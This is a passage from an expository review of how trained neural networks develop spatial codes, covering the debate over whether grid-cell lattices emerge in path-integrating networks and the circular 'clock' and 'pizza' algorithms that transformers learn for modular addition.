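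After training, the network tracked the animal accurately, and some of its units were active at regularly spaced locations. These locations usually formed a rectangular lattice in square arenas and one closer to triangular in triangular and hexagonal arenas. Real grid cells usually have triangular lattices even in square boxes. Cueva and Wei suggested that this was because the rats studied had probably known spaces of other shapes, and proposed checking whether rats raised in a single square enclosure develop square grids.

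Other units were active in bands, along one wall, or in irregular patches. The wall units appeared early in training and the grid-like ones later, the same order in which the corresponding cells mature in young rats. The network seems to have used the walls to correct its errors, since its error grew steadily in open space and fell after the animal met a wall. As a result, it could follow paths at least 10,000 times longer than those in its training without losing track of its position.

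The grid-like units disappeared when Cueva and Wei removed either the noise or the metabolic penalty. They also report that Kanitscheider and Fiete described no grid-like patterns in an earlier study that trained recurrent networks on navigation tasks. Learning to track position is therefore not enough to produce these patterns. Even with the noise and the penalties, the lattices repeated only a few times across the arena and did not come in a range of spacings, so training had not produced a code like the one in the corridor.

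### Place-cell targets and heavy dropout

In DeepMind's *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (Banino, Barry and colleagues, 2018), the network received the animal's forward speed and rate of turning, so it had to keep track of the animal's heading itself. It was given the true position and heading only at the start of each path.

At every step, the network had to reproduce the activity of 256 simulated place cells, with centres scattered at random over a 2.2-metre square, and of 12 cells tuned to head direction. These targets supplied much more information than two coordinates would. An LSTM with 128 units received the inputs and fed a layer of 512 linear units, which fed the outputs. During training, a technique called dropout silenced a random half of the linear units at each step, so the network could not rely on any one of them.

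After 15 seconds of movement, the trained network's estimate of its position was off by an average of 16 centimetres, compared with 91 for an untrained network. Banino and colleagues classed 129 of the 512 linear units, or 25.2 percent, as grid-like. The spacings of these units' lattices clustered around 47, 70 and 106 centimetres. Each spacing is about 1.5 times the one before, a ratio within the range reported for rodents. When the researchers retrained the network 100 times, an average of 23 percent of units were grid-like. No grid-like units appeared without dropout or a similar constraint.

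Banino and colleagues identified these units by measuring how well a map of the repeats in each unit's activity matched rotated copies of itself. A triangular lattice matches after a turn of 60 or 120 degrees but not after 30, 90 or 150. The researchers took the lower of the two matches at 60 and 120 degrees, subtracted the highest of the other three, and counted a unit as grid-like if the result was above 0.37. When they moved each unit's patches of activity to random places, only 5 percent of the resulting maps exceeded that score.

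The experimenters then built the network into an agent that learned by reinforcement to find a hidden goal. The part that controlled the agent's movements received the linear layer's current activity and its recorded activity from when the agent last reached the goal. When the experimenters replaced the recorded activity with activity from another location, the agent went straight to that location and circled it, although the goal wasn't there. This shows that the agent used the layer's code to decide where to go. The agent scored an average of 126.1 when the experimenters silenced the most grid-like quarter of the units in the goal code, compared with 152.5 when they silenced a random quarter. The grid-like units therefore contributed somewhat more than the others.

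### Why the lattice should be triangular

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues proposed an explanation for these patterns in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (2019) and developed it further in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023). They were not satisfied with the earlier networks because Cueva and Wei's grids were square and the units in the DeepMind network scored no higher for grid structure than smoothed random noise. When they removed a wall and let the simulated animal walk out of the arena, the activity of the DeepMind units usually stayed at the value it had at the boundary.

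Their own network was a simple recurrent one with 4,096 units. It received the animal's velocity along the room's two axes and had to reproduce the activity of 512 place cells. They compared it with the DeepMind architecture and with a feedforward network that encoded place-cell activity without any movement. All three responded in the same way to changes in the targets and constraints:

| Place-cell targets | Constraint | Learned maps |
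|---|---|---|
| Broad bumps | None | Square lattices |
| Bumps with an inhibitory surround | None | Irregular patches |
| Bumps with an inhibitory surround | No negative activity (in the feedforward network, no negative weights) | Triangular lattices |

The theory starts from the fact that the last layer of each of these networks has to rebuild the place-cell maps from weighted sums of the hidden units' maps. Baldi and Hornik's result on linear autoencoders implies that, with a squared-error loss, the best single hidden map is the first principal component of the place-cell activity. If the place cells cover the floor evenly, the principal components are very nearly plane waves, which are maps of evenly spaced stripes. The variance each wave accounts for equals its power in the place-cell bump, which measures how much of that wave the bump contains.

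The shape of the bump therefore determines which waves the network should use. Sorscher and colleagues used a target close to a difference of Gaussians: a narrow bell-shaped bump minus a wider one, so that each target unit is excited near its centre and suppressed in a ring around it. Suppose the narrow bump has a width of 1, the wide one a width of 2, and both have the same total activity. The power at wavelength L is then

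(e^(−k²/2) − e^(−2k²))², where k = 2π/L.

| Wavelength | Power in the narrow bump alone | Power in the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (constant activity) | 1 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 0.017 |
| 6.5 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.012 |

A plain bump has the most power at the longest wavelengths. When one bump is subtracted from the other, the two cancel at long wavelengths, and the power peaks at a wavelength of about 6.5. In Sorscher and colleagues' simplified model of training, waves with more variance grow faster, so waves near the peak wavelength eventually dominate a random starting map. This is a claim about which code gradient descent reaches, as well as which code is optimal.

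The bumps are round, so waves of the favoured length work equally well in every direction, as does any combination of them. Stripes, squares, triangles and irregular patches therefore all give the same loss, as do the rotated axes of a linear autoencoder. If the targets are broad relative to the room, the favoured waves are so long that only those parallel to the walls fit, which produces square lattices. Sorscher and colleagues see the same effect in Cueva and Wei's results, although that network's targets were two coordinates, not place cells. With narrower targets, many waves fit, and training mixes them arbitrarily, as in the DeepMind network.

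Nonnegative activity breaks the tie. Sorscher and colleagues write the penalty on negative activity as a power series and show that the first term to distinguish between the tied maps depends on the average of the activity cubed. Cubing a sum of waves multiplies them together in threes. Represent each wave by an arrow that points across its stripes and whose length is the wave's frequency. The product of three waves averages to zero over the floor unless their arrows add up to zero, and three arrows of equal length do so only if they form an equilateral triangle. The best map is therefore

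g(x) = cos(k₁·x) + cos(k₂·x) + cos(k₃·x), with k₁ + k₂ + k₃ = 0.

The three sets of stripes cross at 60 degrees, and the points where all three peak form a triangular lattice. *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (2025) derives the same lattice from three such waves.

The triangular map's advantage is easier to see from the heights of the maps. The triangular map, a sum of three waves, ranges from −1.5 to 3, while the square map, a sum of two waves at right angles, ranges from −2 to 2. When each map is scaled to a variance of 1, avoiding negative activity requires adding a constant of 1.22 to the triangular map, 1.41 to a single set of stripes, and 2 to the square map. Their energies, measured as before by the variance plus the square of the constant, are 2.5, 3 and 5.

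The argument from the cubic term is exact only when the penalty is weak. It also applies to many other nonlinearities that treat positive and negative activity differently, so constraints other than nonnegativity could have the same effect.

### What learning to move adds

The theory explains the lattice without path integration. In *Extracting grid characteristics from spatially distributed place cell inputs using non-negative PCA* (2015), Dordek and colleagues had already produced triangular lattices in a network that only compressed place-cell activity. However, Dorrell and Whittington point out that the lattices in such models fall into two groups, rotated 30 degrees from each other. Because the lattices are not all shifted copies of one another, they lack the property that makes the grid code easy to update. The targets favour a triangular lattice of a certain spacing, and training a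 recurrent network to track movement as well aligns its lattices into a proper module.

These networks produce only one module, though. According to Dorrell and Whittington, this is because the loss measures how well weighted sums of the hidden activity reproduce the targets. As the corridor example showed, weighted sums cannot fully exploit a combination of modules, so forming more than one does little to lower the loss. They also note that recorded place cells fit a plain Gaussian better than a difference of Gaussians, although the theory predicts a preference for one wavelength only with the difference of Gaussians. Schaeffer and colleagues later made such modelling choices the centre of a dispute.

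Other theories don't need these targets. *Actionable Neural Representations* (2022), by Dorrell and colleagues, derives waves from path integration itself. It requires each movement to have a single weight matrix that updates the code correctly from every starting position. Sines and cosines meet this requirement, because

cos(k(x + d)) = cos(kx) cos(kd) − sin(kx) sin(kd),

and for a given step d, the weights cos(kd) and sin(kd) are the same at every x. With nonnegative activity and a loss that stops rewarding the network for separating positions that are already easy to tell apart, several modules become optimal. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization*, trained networks with plain Gaussian targets. They rescaled each movement so that a step of a given length changed the hidden activity by the same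 amount in every direction. This produced triangular lattices, but the researchers had divided the units into modules in advance.

Sorscher and colleagues also examined how their trained network tracks position. With no movement, the network could hold many stable activity patterns, which lay approximately on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Position within a module has this shape because the code repeats in two directions. Earlier researchers had wired the torus into their models by hand, but here training produced it. A velocity signal pushed the activity along the torus in the matching direction. A penalty on the recurrent weights helped the network keep tracking position well beyond the walls of its training arena, which is good evidence that it learned a rule that holds across space rather than memorizing familiar locations.

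It is less clear whether the networks use the triangular lattices to track position. Sorscher and colleagues found that removing the most grid-like units badly damaged path integration, while removing the least grid-like ones did little harm. But Dorrell and Whittington describe later studies of similar networks in which units active in bands did most of the path integration, and the networks could track position without their grid cells. Chu and colleagues propose that the network splits movement across the floor into two one-dimensional problems, which the band units solve, and then combines the bands into a lattice because this helps it match the place-cell targets. If so, the lattice in these networks results more from the targets than from the demands of path integration.

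### The fit to recordings from rats

Sorscher and colleagues argue that any network will tend to develop triangular grids if it has to generate fairly narrow place-cell maps with inhibitory surrounds while keeping its activity nonnegative and as low as possible. On this view, training under these simple, biologically plausible constraints produces grid cells whatever the network's architecture.

They also tested the trained network against recordings of 778 neurons from the entorhinal cortex of rats. Many of these neurons were not grid cells and had irregular maps. They predicted each neuron's map from a weighted combination of the model units' maps, and set an upper limit by measuring how well neurons in one rat predicted those in another. The trained network came close to that limit, while a set of perfect, hand-made grids at several spacings did much worse. The irregular units that developed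 alongside the grids during training accounted for most of the variation that the hand-made grids did not predict.

However, the DeepMind network matched the recorded neurons about as well, even though its grid-like units were no more regular than smoothed noise. Sorscher and colleagues also generated random maps with the same averages and correlations as those neurons, and these maps did about as well. A network can therefore match these recordings closely without having found the grid code.

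## The dispute over how much the grid-cell experiments supplied (from 2022)

The first experiments showed that networks trained to track position can form grids, but not how often they do. To find out, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) trained more than 11,000 networks in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*. Most learned to track position, but few formed grids, and whether they did depended largely on the form of the target they were trained on.

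### Eleven thousand networks

Each network received a starting position in a 2.2-metre square arena and a sequence of velocities, and had to output its position in some form. Schaeffer and colleagues varied most of the choices that earlier researchers had made:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Recurrent architecture | Simple recurrent network, LSTM, and two related designs (GRU and UGRNN) |
| Activation function | Sigmoid, tanh (an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1), ReLU, linear |
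| Optimiser | Stochastic gradient descent, Adam, RMSProp |
| Target | Cartesian coordinates, polar coordinates, or bumps of three shapes |
| Other | Loss, dropout, initial weights, weight penalty, random seed |

For the bump-shaped targets, they also varied the width of the bumps, the inhibitory surround and the number of bumps per target unit. Training every combination would have taken too much computation, so they concentrated on settings close to those that had already produced grids. This made grids more likely than they would have been in an even sample of the settings.

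A network passed the tracking test if its error was below 10 centimetres. The test for grids was lenient, since one unit with a high grid score was enough. According to the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022), nearly 90 percent of the networks learned the task, and only about 10 percent of those had any grid-like activity. The 10 percent figure depends on how many networks the researchers trained at each setting, so the differences between settings are more informative than this figure, which is not a general probability of forming grids.

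### Only one shape of target worked reliably

Schaeffer and colleagues found that networks trained to output Cartesian coordinates, polar coordinates or plain Gaussian bumps formed no grids. Cueva and Wei had obtained lattices from networks trained to output Cartesian coordinates, but those lattices depended on noise in the units and a penalty on activity. Schaeffer and colleagues list neither among the factors they varied, so the two results may not contradict each other.

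Lattices appeared only when the bumps had an inhibitory surround, and only for a narrow range of such bumps. Sorscher and colleagues describe the target in their papers as a narrow Gaussian bump minus a wide one of the same height. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the published code computed a difference of softmaxes instead. A softmax rescales the activities of all the target units so that they sum to 1, which makes the narrow bump much taller than the wide one.

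The heights matter because they determine which wavelength has the most power. Suppose the narrow bump has a width of 1 and the wide one a width of 2. On a two-dimensional floor, a bump's total activity is proportional to its height times the square of its width. With equal heights, the wide bump therefore has four times the total of the narrow one, and the power of the difference is proportional to

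(e^(−k²/2) − 4e^(−2k²))², where k = 2π/wavelength.

The power is 9 for constant activity. The only other peak, at a wavelength of about 4.6, has a power of 0.09, so the best map is flat, with no lattice. If the narrow bump is four times as tall, the totals cancel, so constant activity has no power and the best map has a finite wavelength.

Schaeffer and colleagues then trained networks on differences of Gaussians within the range of heights where the theory allows lattices. Most scored no better than smoothed noise. In one dense sweep, only one of 1,086 runs scored higher than the reference distribution, which came from networks trained on the difference of softmaxes. That run used a difference of Gaussians whose narrow bump was about 3.57 times as tall as its wide one. Two other runs with the same loss, architecture and other settings but different random seeds scored poorly. A good solution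 was therefore available to all three runs, but training reached it from only one starting point.

With softmax targets, the lattice spacing increased with the width of the target bumps, and almost every network formed only one module. To imitate several modules, the researchers combined the spacings from networks trained with different target widths. The ratios between neighbouring spacings were closer to 1 than to the brain's roughly 1.4. DeepMind had reported a ratio of about 1.5 as a similarity with rodents, but Schaeffer and colleagues argue that designers' choices determine such figures and that the figures are therefore not predictions about the brain.

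Finally, they made the targets more like real place cells. Starting from the settings that had worked best, they gave each target unit four bumps on average and varied the widths from 6 centimetres to 1 metre. The networks tracked position as accurately as before, but the grids disappeared.

### The reply and the rejoinder

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022), in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, answered that grid cells "robustly emerge precisely when prior theory predicts they should". Many of the failures fit their theory, because it gives no reason to expect a regular triangular lattice from plain Gaussian bumps or from a mixture of widths that favours no single wavelength.

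Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, responded with new experiments. Three of the disagreements were about facts:

| Question | Sorscher and colleagues | Schaeffer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Do grids survive changes in the width of softmax targets? | Yes, from 11 to 13 cm | Not across 8 to 20 cm |
| Can plain Gaussian targets produce lattices? | Yes, square ones, in a network with an LSTM and 50 percent dropout | Only with such extras, which tracking does not need |
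| Does nonnegative activity favour triangles over squares? | Yes | The same networks form both |

The first two answers are compatible, because grids can be stable over a range of 2 centimetres and still disappear within a range of 12. Schaeffer and colleagues had originally used networks of 1,024 units, so they repeated the test with 4,096, the number in the reply, and found the same sensitivity. In the Gaussian case, they confirmed that the new code produced square lattices, but the lattices disappeared when they reduced the dropout, lowered the learning rate or replaced the Adam optimiser with plain stochastic gradient descent. They also tried Gaussian widths from 5 to 50 centimetres in the simpler network of the earlier papers and found no lattices that stood out from smoothed noise.

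The third result is harder to reconcile with the theory. When Schaeffer and colleagues replaced tanh with ReLU, which prevents negative activity, the scores for triangular lattices rose, but the scores for square lattices rose more. They had trained the networks 20 times longer than Sorscher and colleagues, so stopping training too early does not explain the higher scores for square lattices.

Schaeffer and colleagues also objected that the theory describes the targets, not path integration, since it contains neither velocities nor recurrent connections. It also assumes that no two hidden units have overlapping maps, although trained networks and real modules have many units with nearly identical maps. They therefore doubt that gradient descent generally reaches the theory's optimum in a recurrent network. Their 1,086 runs support this doubt for difference-of-Gaussians targets, but training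 with softmax targets often does reach a lattice.

The match between trained networks and recorded neurons also came into question. Predicting neurons from weighted sums of a model's units is easier when the units vary in many independent ways. The participation ratio measures this variety:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where each λ is the variance along one principal component. Four equal variances give a ratio of 4, while variances of 9 and 1 give only 1.2. Schaeffer and colleagues found that networks with higher ratios predicted mouse neurons better, and two other groups reported the same pattern for macaque vision and human hearing. This is only a correlation, but it agrees with Sorscher and colleagues' own finding that random maps predicted the recordings about as well as their trained network did.

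### What counts as emerging

The two groups agree that path integration does not always produce grids, and that networks with suitable targets can form them. Their remaining disagreement is over what such a result means. Sorscher and colleagues consider the grids emergent because nobody put a lattice into the network, and the theory states the conditions under which one forms. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the researchers chose those conditions to get grids, and so built the grids in indirectly. They point out that the highlights of Sorscher and colleagues' 2023 paper attribute the grids to path integration and nonnegative activity, without mentioning the shape of the targets.

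The targets supply the spacing and the preference for a single wavelength, but they contain no lattice or preferred direction. The arrangement into triangles or squares comes from the training, the constraints and the shape of the room. In these experiments, gradient descent therefore completed a code that the designers had partly specified.

Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London who took no part in the study, told the McGovern Institute that "postdiction" is weaker evidence than prediction. Neural networks have many adjustable settings, so it is less surprising when researchers get one to reproduce a known result. Schaeffer and colleagues think it very unlikely that such networks would have led anyone to predict grid cells before they were discovered.

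Later work supports the critics on the narrower claim. *Hexagons all the way down* describes the link between grid cells and path integration in the early models as weak. The network in *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* tracks position without forming any grid cells. Its designers conclude that other spatial cells can also track position, and that networks need further tasks or constraints to learn grid cells.

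### Several modules without a map to copy

The critics also found a way to produce grids themselves. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Supervised Learning of Representations for Space Generates Multi-Modular Grid Cells*, trained a recurrent network that received velocities but no target positions or place cells. Instead, the loss specified how the codes for different positions should relate to one another. It had four parts:

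- Different paths to the same place should end in the same code. The researchers produced such paths by shuffling the order of the steps. For example, going 2 metres east, 1 metre north and 1 metre west ends at the same point in any order.
- Positions that are far apart should have clearly different codes.
- Steps of equal length should change the activity by equal amounts, whatever their direction.
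- The codes should take up as little of the available range of activity patterns as possible.

The network also had to keep its activity nonnegative and its total squared activity constant. It learned a mapping that gave each velocity its own recurrent weight matrix. After training, the units formed several modules with different spacings, and the code still worked in larger arenas without further training.

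The designers no longer supplied a map of the room, but they still supplied its axes, because the velocities came as steps along two fixed directions. Shuffling the steps also supplied information about which paths meet, which the network would otherwise have had to learn. Schaeffer and colleagues chose the losses partly by considering what is special about the grid code. In their 2022 paper, they had proposed that several of its known properties, including its large capacity and tolerance of errors, might be enough to produce it. Their own criticism of designing with the answer in mind therefore applies here too, though less strongly, because capacity and tolerance of errors are useful in any code for position, while the softmax targets did nothing to improve tracking.

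### Why several modules need a nonlinear loss

Dorrell and Whittington, in their 2026 review, tried to explain why different models had produced such different codes. They compared the best nonnegative codes under different demands. If there are more units than positions to distinguish, place cells are best in every case. With fewer units, the best code depends on the loss and on whether the network has to track movement:

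| | Linear loss | Nonlinear loss |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | Place cells | Cells active at several irregular locations |
| Position and path integration | One grid module | Several grid modules |

Grid cells are not the most efficient code for position alone. All the units in a module share the same lattice, so two places one lattice step apart produce the same response in every unit. Rotating or stretching some of the lattices would help to tell such places apart, and only path integration gives a reason to keep them aligned.

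To see the difference between the two losses, suppose a network has 20 units for distinguishing positions in a very long corridor. The units could form one module of 20, in which a single unit has an activity of 1 at each position, or two modules of 9 and 11, with one active unit in each. To keep the total squared activity at 1, each of the two active units would have an activity of 1/√2.

One linear loss is the average similarity between the codes for two random positions, where similarity is calculated by multiplying each unit's activities in the two codes and adding the products. In the single module, two positions share their active unit 1 time in 20, so the average is 0.05. In the pair of modules, they share both active units 1 time in 99, with a similarity of 1, and exactly one of them 18 times in 99, with a similarity of ½. The average is 10/99, or about 0.10. The single module therefore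 has the lower loss.

The nonlinear loss from *Actionable Neural Representations* measures confusion between two codes as

exp(−d²/2σ²),

where d is the distance between the codes and σ sets how far apart they need to be. Once two codes are clearly separate, moving them further apart gains almost nothing. Let σ² be 0.1. Identical codes then score 1, codes that share one of their two active units score 0.007, and codes that share neither score almost 0.

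| Arrangement | Average similarity (linear) | Average confusion (nonlinear) |
|---|---|---|
| One module of 20 | 0.05 | 0.050 |
| Modules of 9 and 11 | 0.10 | 0.011 |

Two modules do better under the nonlinear loss because they produce far fewer identical codes, and the partial overlaps that count against them in the linear loss hardly matter. Dorrell and Whittington know of only two models in which several aligned modules form because they are the best solution. One is in *Actionable Neural Representations*, which they co-wrote, and the other is the 2023 network of Schaeffer and colleagues, which uses the same nonlinear term.

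*Spatial periodicity in grid cell firing is explained by a neural sequence* also arrives at a single module, but by mathematical proof. It assumes that the order in which cells fire must identify the path an animal has taken. It proves that the cells must then fire at regularly repeating locations, and that the most efficient solution is a triangular lattice with only seven cells. This shows that the code is optimal for the task, but not that gradient descent would find it.

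### Objections to the review

Dorrell and Whittington take a milder view than Schaeffer and colleagues. They think a theory can be sensitive to parameters and still be right, because the brain could use the parameters that work. They are more troubled by the targets' inhibitory surround, which recorded place cells seem to lack. They conclude that recurrent networks "robustly learn grid cells" when the networks have to track movement and encode position under biological constraints, although nobody yet knows exactly which constraints are necessary.

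The journal eLife published the review with reports from three reviewers, who all thought it overstated the experimental evidence that grid cells serve path integration. One pointed out that path integration is hard to isolate in rodents. Grid patterns also become irregular in large or three-dimensional spaces, where animals can still track their movements to some extent. Dorrell and Whittington agreed to tone down the review's claims about the evidence.

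A reviewer raised another objection, close to Schaeffer and colleagues' own. The reviewer argued that researchers using network models such as Sorscher and colleagues' try to establish what grid cells are for while also searching for the parameters that produce them. If researchers adjust the parameters until grids appear, their appearance is little evidence that the task explains them. Dorrell and Whittington replied that a theory always includes its parameters, and that one which works only within a certain range is limited to that range. This defends the theory as a model of the brain, but the reviewer's objection still applies to the question of what gradient descent finds unaided, because someone had to find the range.

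The reviewers also questioned two steps in the review's argument. They noted that real grid cells within a module differ slightly in orientation and spacing, so a model may not be wrong just because its lattices are not perfect shifted copies. They also suggested that if path integration and efficiency explain one module but not several, the others may have a separate purpose. Dorrell and Whittington accepted that this was possible but said no alternative theory yet exists.

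### Networks that track position without their grid units

Schøyen and colleagues, and later Pettersen and colleagues, found that in some trained networks band units do the tracking and the grid units are dispensable. Dorrell and Whittington endorse Chu and colleagues' explanation that the bands split the task into two one-dimensional problems.

Each group of band units works like a dial. Suppose the bands are 60 centimetres apart. A 15-centimetre step straight across them turns the dial by a quarter turn, or 90 degrees. A step of the same length at 60 degrees to that direction moves the animal only 7.5 centimetres across the bands, so the dial turns by 45 degrees. Two dials for different directions are enough to locate the animal within one repeat of the lattice.

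The two dials are also enough to build the lattice. A triangular map is a sum of three waves whose arrows add up to zero, so the waves' angles at any location also add up to zero. If the first two dials read 40 and 100 degrees, the third angle must be −140 degrees. A grid unit can therefore combine the two dials into a triangular map without contributing to the tracking.

The brain seems to work differently. In the leading models of its circuit, each grid cell excites cells with the same lattice that respond only to movement in one direction. These cells excite grid cells whose lattices are shifted in that direction, which moves the activity along. Measured connections between two layers of the entorhinal cortex match this arrangement, but Dorrell and Whittington know of no network trained on path integration that has been shown to use it. Trained units can therefore resemble grid cells while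 calculating position by a different method.

### Grids from predicting the next sensation

In May 2026, *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, by Wang, Morris and colleagues, reported a network that develops both place cells and grid cells without having either as a training target. Half of its 2,048 units received sensory and motion signals, and the other half received input only from within the network. At each step, the network had to predict the next sensory observation from a partly masked version of the current one and the animal's turn and speed.

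In the main run, 307 units met the criteria for place cells and 58 met those for grid cells. Across ten random seeds, the number of place cells was stable (mean 299, standard deviation 5), but the number of grid cells varied widely (mean 30, standard deviation 19). Wang and colleagues also trained 1,000 networks with different levels of noise, masking and memory decay. For these networks they lowered the required grid score from 0.3 to 0.1; in the main run, 542 units would have passed the lower threshold. Place cells appeared at nearly all settings, while grid-like patterns appeared mainly at high noise and low masking.

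Wang and colleagues explain the two codes as solutions to different parts of the prediction problem. To fill in masked input, the network has to recognise which place the remaining input comes from, and units tied to single places help with that. To predict what comes next, it has to update its represented position, which a grid code makes simple. Without retraining on position, the network also reproduced several findings from animals. Place cells appeared before grid cells, and grid patterns broke up when a maze divided the room into corridors.

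The designers still supplied several conditions, and the grid cells depended on some of them:

| What the designers supplied | What happened when they changed it |
|---|---|
| Each unit only excites or only inhibits others, as most neurons do | Grid cells fell from 58 to 3 without this rule |
| No trainable bias in any unit | No grid cells passed the test once biases could change |
| Noise that grows with a unit's activity | Fewer grid-like patterns at low noise |
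| Partial masking of the sensory input | Grid-like patterns disappeared at high masking |
| Turn and speed as motion signals | Grid cells still formed without any motion signal |

The first two results suggest that inhibition within the network helps create the lattice. A trainable bias can keep activity low without inhibition, but the lattice then fails to form. The sensory targets were 1,024 channels of random noise, smoothed so that neighbouring places gave similar readings. Unlike the difference of softmaxes, they were not designed to favour a particular wavelength, which makes the result better evidence for unaided discovery than the earlier experiments. However, the network formed only one module, and the main experiments did not test whether removing the grid units would worsen its predictions.

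The sensory input also contained more of the reference frame than the motion signals suggest. Each place in the room had a fixed set of readings, whichever way the animal faced, so the network received a room-centred signal at every step. Its target was also room-centred. A real animal's view changes when it turns its head, so a network trained on such views would also have to learn to separate where it is from where it is looking.

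## A network invents a circular code for addition (from 2022)

The grid-cell experiments often left it unclear whether the networks needed the lattices they formed. For a smaller task, modular addition, researchers have read the learned code out of a network's weights and shown that the network depends on it. Adding two whole numbers modulo p means dividing their sum by p and keeping the remainder. Clocks add hours modulo 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Headings add modulo 360, so a cup at 270 degrees that turns by 150 degrees ends up at 60.

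### Memorising first, generalising much later

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on part of the table for an operation, such as addition or division modulo 97, and the networks had to fill in the rest. Each number had its own arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 8 comes after 7. For such a network, multiplying the nonzero numbers modulo 97 is the same task as adding modulo 96 with the symbols renamed.

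Power and colleagues trained a network on half of the division table in their most extreme run. It got nearly all the training examples right within 1,000 steps but needed almost a million to do as well on the other examples, and it showed very little sign of generalising for the first 100,000. The researchers called this delayed generalisation grokking.

The length of the delay depended on how much of the table the network was trained on. On a related task, combining permutations of five objects, networks usually learned the whole pattern eventually, but near 25 to 30 percent of the table, each percentage point less data increased the typical training time by 40 to 50 percent. With much more data, accuracy on seen and unseen entries rose together. On some tables, such as the one for x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, networks only memorised their examples, even when trained on 95 percent of the entries.

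Grokking alone doesn't show that a network has invented a code. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced the same delay on images, language and molecules, and Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it even in linear regression. The output weights of a network that had learned modular addition provided better evidence. When Power and colleagues plotted them, the numbers formed a ring that could be traced by repeatedly adding 8.

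### The algorithm in the weights

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how such a network gets its answers. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30 percent of the 12,769 sums modulo 113. Its first layer turned each number a into a point on each of a few circles, with the coordinates

cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p).

The frequency k is how many times the numbers from 0 to p go round the circle. The middle layers add the angles of the two numbers, using the identities

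cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y,
sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.

The last layer then gives each candidate answer c the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is right.

For addition modulo 12 with k = 1, each number is 30 degrees further round the circle than the one before. To add 9 and 5, we start with their positions: 9 is at 270 degrees, with coordinates (0, −1), and 5 is at 150 degrees, with coordinates (−0.87, 0.5). The identities give a cosine of 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5 and a sine of (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the coordinates of the point at 60 degrees, which matches the sum of the angles, since 270 + 150 = 420 is 60 more than a full turn. The number at 60 degrees is 2, which scores 1. Its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

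Modulo 113, the neighbours are much closer. On any single circle the best wrong answer scores 0.998, so a little noise could change the result. Adding up the scores from several circles helps, because neighbours on one circle can be far apart on another. For example, modulo 12, a second circle with k = 5 separates 2 from 3 by 150 degrees. The right answer then scores 2 in total, and no wrong answer scores more than 1. Nanda and colleagues' network used five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Unlike a single grid module, each of these circles already gives every number its own position, so the others serve only to make the answer less sensitive to noise.

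The researchers tested this account by removing parts of the trained network. If the account is right, the hidden layer needs only ten directions of activity, a sine and a cosine for each of the five circles.

| What the network kept | Loss |
|---|---|
| Everything | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Only the five frequencies in its outputs | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Only the ten directions in its hidden layer | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
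| Everything in its hidden layer except those ten directions | 5.27 |

Removing the circles made the network do worse than guessing evenly among the 113 answers, which would give a loss of 4.73. Keeping only the circles made it do better than the original network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs also raised the loss considerably, while removing any of the other 51 did no harm.

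Nanda and colleagues made similar cuts at earlier stages of training. In the first 1,400 steps, the network memorised its examples without using the five frequencies. Over the next 8,000 steps, the code was forming and the network relied on those frequencies increasingly, but it did no better on unseen sums. Its accuracy on unseen sums improved suddenly between steps 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed what was left of the memorised solution.

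### Clocks and pizzas

The identities require multiplication, which is awkward for units that only add and clip. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues found that some networks use the same circles without multiplying. They called this algorithm the pizza and Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the clock.

A pizza network averages the two points instead of adding their angles. For 9 and 5 modulo 12, the average lies at 210 degrees, halfway between the centre and the edge. For 1 and 1, which also add up to 2, it lies on the edge at 30 degrees, in the opposite direction. The averages of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, and each sum has its own line. The network only has to find the nearest line, which requires absolute values that a pair of ReLU units can compute. The region around each line looks like two facing slices of pizza.

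The method fails when the two points are opposite each other. The sums 10 + 4 and 11 + 5 have different answers, 2 and 4, but in both cases the average is at the exact centre. In general, the pizza multiplies the clock's score by

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)|,

which is 0.5 for 9 and 5 and zero for opposite points. A pizza network therefore needs several circles even without noise.

Zhong and colleagues used this factor to tell the algorithms apart in networks that added modulo 59. When they isolated single circles in one network, the pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variance in the outputs, and the clock formula explained 75 percent. That network got 33 percent of sums right with one circle and 91 percent with three.

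The algorithm a network learned depended largely on its attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much each input contributes. Learned attention can multiply one signal by another, while constant attention can only average them. Zhong and colleagues mixed the two in different proportions. Networks with mostly learned attention tended to use the clock algorithm, and those with mostly constant attention used the pizza algorithm. Wider networks needed a larger share of learned attention to use the clock algorithm, probably because their other layers could do more of the computation.

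In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues dispute this division. They examined the signals entering the hidden units of a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained. In both, these signals formed the same disc of averaged points. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice". But Zhong and colleagues also based their distinction on the networks' outputs, which depended strongly on a − b in one network and much less in the other.

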